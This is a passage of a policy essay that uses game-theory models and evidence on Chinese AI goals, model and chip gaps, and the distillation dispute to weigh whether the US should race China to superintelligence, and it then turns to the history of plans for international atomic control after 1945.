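A small change can turn one game into another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country, winning is worth 10, losing −8 and a catastrophe −40. A catastrophe strikes both countries, whoever causes it. Its probability is q if one country builds and r if both do. If both build and avoid a catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

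A country that builds alone wins with probability 1 − q and suffers a catastrophe with probability q, so on average it gets 10(1 − q) − 40q, or 10 − 50q. The country that abstains gets −8(1 − q) − 40q, or −8 − 32q. If both build and avoid catastrophe, each gets 1 on average, halfway between 10 and −8. Including the probability r of a catastrophe when both build, each gets 1 − 41r on average.

| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | This country alone builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Result |
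|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, r = 10% | 5 | 7.5 | −3.1 | −9.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 20%, r = 30% | 5 | 0 | −11.3 | −14.4 | Stag hunt |
| q = 5%, r = 30% | 5 | 7.5 | −11.3 | −9.6 | Chicken |
| q = 20%, r = 50% | 5 | 0 | −19.5 | −14.4 | Abstaining is best whatever the rival does |

The values of winning, losing and catastrophe are the same in every row, so whether building is rational depends only on the odds. If the rival holds back, building is rational when 10 − 50q is more than 5, which means q must be below 10%. If the rival also builds, building is rational when 1 − 41r is more than −8 − 32q. This requires r to be below about 26% when q is 5%, and below about 38% when q is 20%.

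So two officials could agree on everything China is doing and still disagree about whether to build, because one puts the risk from a lone builder at 5% and the other at 20%. Experts disagree by that much too. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% thought outcomes as bad as human extinction were at least 10% likely. The survey asked about advanced AI in general, so its answers aren't estimates of q, but they show that many researchers fall on each side of 10%, as the two officials do.

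The choice also depends on how much winning is worth. If winning is worth 20 instead of 10, the stag hunt in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone builder now gets 8, more than the 5 from mutual restraint. If winning is worth only 6, building against a restrained rival is worse than restraint once the risk passes about 2%.

The benefit of winning the race is just as uncertain. Some writers expect superintelligence to make it possible to disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AI as capable as humans would upset the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors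 destructive power.

Researchers who add catastrophe to their models also find more room for cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from the game that favours racing. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended his version of the race to include growing risks of misuse and loss of control, and concluded that these could create conditions for cooperation.

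### What a lead changes

The example treats the two countries as equals, although Washington believes it is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, allows for a lead. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win.

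If the rivals are equal, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little technological uncertainty, the formulas produce a stag hunt once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, while the laggard does better by racing. The leader would still win about 62% of the time after pausing against a racing laggard, so rushing mostly adds danger. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. On these assumptions, a large American lead is a reason for the United States to slow down, and it makes China the harder country to persuade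 to pause. A leader that puts the harm from a catastrophe below that range still races.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would bring a moratorium closer. This part of their argument is weaker because it relies on expert statements, opinion polls and government measures that began in 2023, among them Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

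### How racing wears away safety

So far the odds of catastrophe have been fixed, but developers can raise them by skimping on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much to skimp. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.

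The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Danger rises with enmity and falls when µ is high, meaning that capability counts for more than risk-taking. More teams usually make things worse. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, two teams take full precautions, while five accept a 60% chance of disaster.

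Their surprising result concerns information. For two teams with the same µ and enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- zero if neither team knows either capability, including its own;
- one in three if each team knows only its own;
- five in twelve if both teams know both.

A team that knows nothing already has an even chance of winning, and at these settings a small cut in safety would do it as much harm as good, but a team that knows it is weak has more to gain from taking risks. When everything is public, the leader drops its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. With enmity at 1, a leader 0.3 ahead of its rival in capability picks a safety level of 0.3, which causes a disaster 70% of the time.

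There are exceptions. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all teams' capabilities are public, though it is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, including its own.

This weakens the case for having governments disclose large training runs. In a close race, disclosure without a limit on those runs could help each side judge when to cut corners. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team races and none can agree to stop. In a stag hunt, each hunter has to see that the others are still at their posts. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

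### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from assumptions that supporters of a race already make and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and it requires a way around nuclear deterrence.
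2. States understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and may sabotage or attack it before it is finished.
4. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that lost control of it. The sudden leap in the first premise leaves the least time to learn how to control it.
5. Even if control holds, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.
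6. Each state would therefore rather that neither built than that both raced, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt.

They consider three reasons the race might not lead to war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no race to win. The Americans might keep the project secret, but data centres, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

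Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, are less sure that anyone would attack. They argue that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

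A government could also accept the military prize but doubt the catastrophe, as Trump does when he calls the warnings a hoax. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that it is more likely if the first premise is true, and that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both states to prefer restraint. That threshold seems too low. In the worked example, a 5% risk from a lone builder is not negligible, yet each country would still build if the other held back. The game is a stag hunt only if the risk is large compared with the prize.

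A state may also trust itself more than its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. If Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than human extinction, it will build. Katzke and Futerman reply that both states would still prefer that neither built. But self-trust can also make each state prefer building alone to neither building. In the worked example, suppose each country puts the risk at 5% if it builds alone and 20% if its rival does, with r at 30%. Each then gets 7.5 from building alone, −11.3 if both build and −14.4 if only the rival does. This puts both countries in a prisoner's dilemma, although they would be in a stag hunt if they applied the 20% figure to themselves as well.

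Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety depends on this kind of self-trust. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not strike first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. They add that it assumes a government that won the race would make safety a priority, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

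The premise about survival also makes trust harder to achieve. Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work, and that fear of a race might be enough enforcement. In the stag hunt from the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do the same. But a state that puts survival above everything may regard losing as no better than catastrophe. If losing is also worth −40, the required confidence rises to about 78%. This is Jervis's point about the harm of being cheated. Inspectors might still provide that much confidence, but they would have a harder job than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests.

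Even so, the argument weakens the case for racing. A system powerful enough to make second place intolerable would also be terrible to lose control of, so anyone who defends racing by citing the decisive advantage of winning has to count that risk too.

### Can talk of a race start one?

A stag hunt can fail because of what the players say about each other. Jervis noticed that a hunter who voices a suspicion that someone will desert makes the others more likely to desert, which gives him more reason to desert too. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of describing AI as a race as well as those of an actual race. They were concerned about corner-cutting on safety and governance and about a greater chance of conflict. Critics of the arms-race framing argue that describing AI as a contest that one side must win can help to turn it into one.

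Suppose that Chinese leaders in the stag hunt above think there is a 50% chance that the United States would hold back if they did. Since that is above the 38% threshold, they should hold back. If American speeches about winning no matter what reduce their estimate to 20%, they should build. Americans could then cite China's decision as evidence that they were right about China, even though their own speeches had prompted it.

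The charge that rhetoric caused the race has less force in the other games. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries build regardless of what the other says. In chicken, a convincing promise to build might make the rival hold back. So someone who blames the rhetoric is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that mutual restraint was each side's first choice.

Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology leaders promoting that story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The two accounts aren't independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer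 article and Rendall and colleagues rely on his later work. They are also better evidence of who has spread the story in Washington than of its effect in Beijing.

That effect is hard to isolate, because China reacts to what the United States does as well as to what Americans say. The chip controls of 2022 were probably a clearer signal than any speech. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* acknowledged in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its goals for global leadership in AI. American rhetoric may have intensified the competition, but it did not create those goals. Mistaken beliefs can also intensify a rivalry, as when Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

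## Is China pursuing the same goal, and how close is it?

The argument for racing starts from the claim that China is building the same thing as the United States. Several Chinese companies are clearly building general-purpose models not far behind the best American ones. It is much less clear that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence, as researchers define it, before the United States does. Specialists mostly argue about a nearer goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Many expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI.

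### What the government has asked for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes the plan as China's central document on AI and a considerable step towards becoming a global technology superpower. But the plan's main numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry, and it set no date for AGI.

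Later documents put more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 directed ministries and local governments to bring AI into science, manufacturing, consumer goods, public services and administration. It set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, call for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

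Xi's 2026 speeches have a similar emphasis. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran reported. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

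Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, which he wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders wanted AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports. They had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

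That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States also leaves frontier models to private companies. The fair comparison is between those companies and their Chinese counterparts.

### What the laboratories want

Chinese executives talk about AGI much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, and that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the starting point on the way to superintelligence. Wu was speaking at Alibaba's cloud-computing conference and had a commercial interest in the prediction, as do American executives who make similar ones.

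The state has given the industry some support. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing "general AI", although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose systems such as chatbots. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The money was for the whole industry, from chips to applications, so it is weak evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI. The travel advice suggests that Beijing thinks its researchers have secrets worth protecting.

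Spending gives a rough idea of how hard each side is pushing. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026) put US investment in data centres at about $1 trillion in a single fiscal year. The comparison is unfair to China in one respect, because its companies can't buy all the chips they want.

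"China very much sees it as a race," Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, said of AI in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. She added that Chinese leaders regard AI as a "power maximiser". In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said Beijing was more interested in deploying AI across its economy. "AI isn't the moon landing," she said, and China could gain great influence by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere, even if the United States kept the best models. Both could be right, because a government can compete hard for markets, military strength and influence without believing that the first to build a particular system wins permanently.

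After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump told reporters that Xi had said "the two countries are fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). The remark is limited evidence of China's goal because it is one leader's recollection of a private talk, and it is unclear what "it" refers to.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone, including an American laboratory or the Pentagon, can download and adapt them. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that the Chinese state is racing for a decisive advantage, since a government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the contest would hardly allow it for long. The government might stop the releases if Chinese models took the lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought this unlikely to happen soon, because projects around the world that build on Chinese models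 bring China goodwill and commercial advantages.

### How far behind is China?

In September 2026, Trump first put the American lead at "a year" (ABP Live, *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*) and later at "maybe a year and a half" (Hindustan Times, *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic's Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears*).

Most measurements show a smaller gap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale and measures how long China takes to match each American advance. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It had earlier put open-weight models from all countries about three months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models itself, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber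 tasks.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests, are harder to convert into time. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, put its own best open-weight model at 46.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 44. The top score had risen by five points since early September, so a gap of about 12 points may be smaller than it sounds. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 46 on the same version of the index.

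People in the industry have also tended to give shorter estimates of the US lead than Trump's. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* collected several in January 2026. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said three to six months, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said six. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said "nanoseconds", but he wanted permission to sell China more chips, so he gained from making export controls look futile. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a Chinese company matches each new best American model in roughly six to eighteen months.

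Sheehan's range includes Trump's figure, so a lead of a year or more is possible. Most published tests cover only models that companies have released, so if American laboratories are using much better ones internally, the real lead is longer than the tests show. Models can also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary work, so the results might overstate the ability of Chinese models if their developers trained them with those tests in mind. But Trump has cited no measurement for his figure, and most existing measurements suggest a lead of between four months and a year.

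A seven-month lead is short for someone deciding whether to stop. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in well under a year. How likely they are to keep up that pace depends on their chip supply and on how much their progress depends on American models.

### The chip gap

The United States is further ahead in chips than in models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that there was "a really big difference" in the quality and quantity of chips each country could make. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year.

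In data Epoch AI published in 2025, about 75% of the total performance of large AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and relied on public information. Chinese owners may have had more reason than American ones not to disclose theirs, so the real gap could be smaller. China also has advantages, including a skilled workforce and the capacity to generate electricity, according to PolitiFact's experts. Arcesati told the BBC that Chinese AI companies pay much less for power.

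Chinese models are only months behind, which is surprising given how much less computing power their developers have. Part of the explanation is efficiency, since companies short of chips work hard to need fewer. Chinese developers have also rented American chips abroad, and PolitiFact noted that American authorities have caught people smuggling such chips into China. Finally, following is easier than leading, because the follower already knows that something can be done and often roughly how.

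### The copying dispute

American officials give another explanation, that Chinese companies copy stronger models through a technique called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. IANS's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026) explains that this appeals to developers because they can reproduce capabilities without paying the full cost of training a frontier model.

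The accusations grew more serious during 2026. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the American government made its own complaint about the laboratories' intellectual property. The Chinese foreign ministry called it "utterly groundless" and told Washington to "stop technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). Bessent announced an investigation in July. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the claims were groundless, that many AI companies use distillation,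 and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Developers everywhere use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But that doesn't rebut the American charge, which is that companies used false accounts to distil a competitor's model against its terms. Outsiders can't easily judge the charge, because the American companies hold the account records and have a commercial interest in the case. Trump was relaxed about it. "They're looking at us, and we're looking at them," he told reporters in July, according to IANS.

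If the accusation is true, it weakens the race argument. A laboratory that depends on copying can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to pass, because it learns from the leader's newest answers. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would have nothing newer to copy and would probably slow down too. An official who says both that China depends on American models and that it will surge ahead as soon as America pauses has to explain how it would do so.

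Chinese companies would probably still make some progress on their own if American companies paused. DeepSeek has published training methods that American researchers have studied and used, and copying another model's answers can't by itself produce a new method. Nobody outside the companies can say how much a pause would slow China's progress, because they don't know how much of it depends on copying.

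### Rules at home and proposals abroad

China regulates some AI strictly, although people who make the race argument sometimes assume it does not regulate AI at all. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what those services may produce, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models before launch. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. China had no general AI law when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote, although the government had been working on one since 2023 and the Party had proposed an "AI security oversight system" in a 2024 resolution. In February 2025, Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

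These measures slow companies down a little, which a government that cared only about winning would avoid. But they mostly protect the Party's control of information and hold companies responsible for what their products do. They do not limit how capable a model can be or how much compute a developer can use to train it.

Many Chinese specialists seem less worried than their American colleagues about losing control of AI. *САЩ и Китай влизат в нов етап на битката за ИИ*, a Bulgarian report in Fakti that draws on The New York Times, says experts and technology executives in China think AI is unlikely to become stronger than the state, which can cut off its internet connection or electricity or pursue the people responsible. The Chinese government concentrates on cybercrime, malicious code and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Bessent has named some of the same dangers, along with AI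 agents that nobody can control, as possible subjects for the talks with China.

Beijing's proposals for the rest of the world are mainly about access to AI and a say in the rules. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The next month in Shanghai, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role. Such a system would suit China, which is strong in cheap open models and has many friends among developing states. None of these proposals includes a halt to AI development.

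### Why a pause looks different from behind

The evidence suggests that Chinese companies, with their government's encouragement, will probably go on building more capable general-purpose models, and that they would continue for at least a while if American companies stopped. It does not show that Beijing is determined to reach superintelligence first whatever the danger. Kelly and Feng point out that China has little interest in building a model that could turn on everyone, and the same applies to the US government. If Beijing mainly wants cheap and capable AI throughout its economy, it would give up less by accepting a ceiling on the most powerful models than the race argument assumes, and the stag hunt becomes a more plausible description than the prisoner's dilemma.

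Yet when Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown, Beijing reacted with suspicion. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Fakti, The New York Times found that many people in China saw such warnings as "fear marketing" meant to hold back Chinese companies. They had some grounds, since Amodei also asked Washington to keep China from buying the best chips.

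China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" now had AI that could find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. KPBS reported that he had American models in mind. From his position, the other side already has the dangerous systems, so an agreement to build nothing better would leave China exposed to them.

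The effect of a pause on the gap would depend on its terms. If China is seven months behind, an agreement that made every developer stop where it is would keep the United States seven months ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. An agreement that banned only models better than the best existing one would let Chinese companies keep working until they reached that level, and the American lead would disappear. Trump, who has said that Beijing wants to stop American progress, seems to expect something like the second kind of agreement, while Beijing suspects the first.

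Even a shared ceiling might not reassure China, because the United States would still have far more chips and could pull ahead again soon after the agreement ended. Lee said in the KPBS report that Beijing would naturally ask what working together on safety could mean while Washington denied it the best computing. But two weeks after criticising Amodei's essay, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and said it should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

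## Why did the plans for international control of the atom fail after 1945?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, a far clearer lead than it has over China in AI. Several American officials wanted to trade that lead for an agreement, because they expected it to last only a few years and saw no defence against the weapon. In June 1946 the US government formally proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union answered that the United States should give up its bombs first. Neither government moved far from its position over the next two and a half years. Stalin would probably have built a bomb whatever Washington offered.

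### Warnings before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had fled the German occupation and was advising the Manhattan Project, made the first serious appeal for international control. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Soviet physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy would delay a Soviet bomb only briefly, while early disclosure might build some trust. Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt asked for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but it did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing factories and weapons (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

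Bohr left the meeting believing that he had made an impression, but he had come across mainly as a possible security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short memorandum refusing to tell the world about the bomb and ordering enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking to the Russians. They guarded the memorandum so closely that after Roosevelt's death American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one.

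Roosevelt's science advisers were closer to Bohr's view. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had negotiated post-war atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the matter. Five days later Bush and his colleague James Conant gave Stimson their advice. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, they expected the American and British lead to last at most three or four years, after which only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security.

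In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued that if the United States first used the bomb to destroy a Japanese city without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban the weapon. The Franck Report recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. It also addressed how to enforce an agreement, which Bohr had left open. It said that signatures alone would not be enough, and suggested rationing uranium or tracking where all of it went. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August without holding a demonstration first.

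### Stimson's direct approach

In a paper he gave President Harry Truman in July 1945, Stimson argued for going slowly on sharing atomic information until the Soviet government granted its citizens constitutional rights. By September he thought such a demand would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, proposed approaching Moscow directly, after consulting the British. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if the other two governments did the same. It would impound its existing bombs on condition that none of the three governments used one unless all agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

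Stimson knew that this might help the Soviet Union get the bomb a little sooner. He expected it to have one in four to twenty years, and thought the timing mattered less than whether it would then be a cooperative partner. If Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, Soviet leaders would become more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He wanted the offer to come from the United States alone, because he doubted that Moscow would take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small countries. But he did not say how either side would check that the other had stopped.

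The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. His successor, Robert Patterson, supported it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Others left the meeting thinking that Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb itself, a confusion that Zaidi and Dafoe blame partly on Stimson's own unclear memorandum.

Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred a plan from Bush that went through the new United Nations, the route Stimson had warned against. The plan appealed to Byrnes because it put off dealing directly with the Soviets on substantive matters, according to a history published by the US Energy Department's information office, OSTI. In its three stages, countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections and exchange more sensitive information, and finally the United States would convert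 its bombs to peaceful uses.

Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and Bush suggested voluntarily making the material unavailable for bombs "without a period of preparation", so that other countries need not fear a sudden attack. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the following month with twelve members.

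### Why inspectors would not be enough

The Americans now needed a detailed plan to bring to the Commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley power scheme, chaired the consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their main scientific influence, and the other three were industrial executives. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

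The consultants first considered outlawing atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check compliance, but they concluded unanimously that this would fail if national governments ran their own atomic industries.

The first problem was technical. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that enormous plants separate from the common form, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Peaceful power programmes use the same mines, plants and reactors. Lawful and unlawful work therefore look the same for most of the production process, and an inspector has to judge what the operator intends to do with the product.

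Inspection would also require many people; the consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that separated uranium-235 by diffusion. They would have to check individuals as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few good scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and would struggle to find a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

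Inspections would also cause political friction. Foreign officials with special privileges would be questioning people in mines and factories, and some governments would obstruct or bribe them, or be accused of it. Every such incident would cast doubt on a country's good faith. A government that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start its own secret programme, so inspections could contribute to the cheating they were meant to prevent.

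### An authority that owned the mines

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. This was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were known in relatively few places. Thorium, a more common metal, can also yield bomb material, but only when used with uranium.

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium. It would mine and refine the ore, run the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives, partly so that nobody else would know more about them than it did. Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors. They could also run power reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.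 The consultants expected that the Authority's own plants would have to supply about half of all atomic power.

If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a breach as soon as it opens. Inspectors don't have to establish the mine's purpose, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light", meaning that other governments could react without waiting for proof that the ore would end up in a bomb.

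A government might still send troops to seize an Authority plant on its territory. The consultants thought no sign of danger could be clearer. To limit what a government would gain from a seizure, they wanted to distribute plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" between nations. A country that seized the plants within its borders would know that its rivals could seize similar ones. The balance would also have left each country about equally placed if the system collapsed.

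A warning is useful only if it comes well before the cheater has a bomb. The time between starting to cheat and gaining the forbidden capability is now called breakout time. The consultants put it at two or three years for a government that diverted the fuel of one licensed power reactor to make a small number of weapons.

That estimate relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel with another form of the same element that would spoil it for bombs and be hard to remove. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could remove it. Others had doubts as soon as the report came out on 28 March, and Groves convened leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much safety denaturing offered, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. The idea has not held up since. Without denaturing, licensed reactors would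 have needed much closer supervision, and more work would have been classed as dangerous, to the disadvantage of national industries.

International ownership would have come in stages, covering raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, leaving Washington to decide that later "in the light of all the facts of the world situation".

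### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

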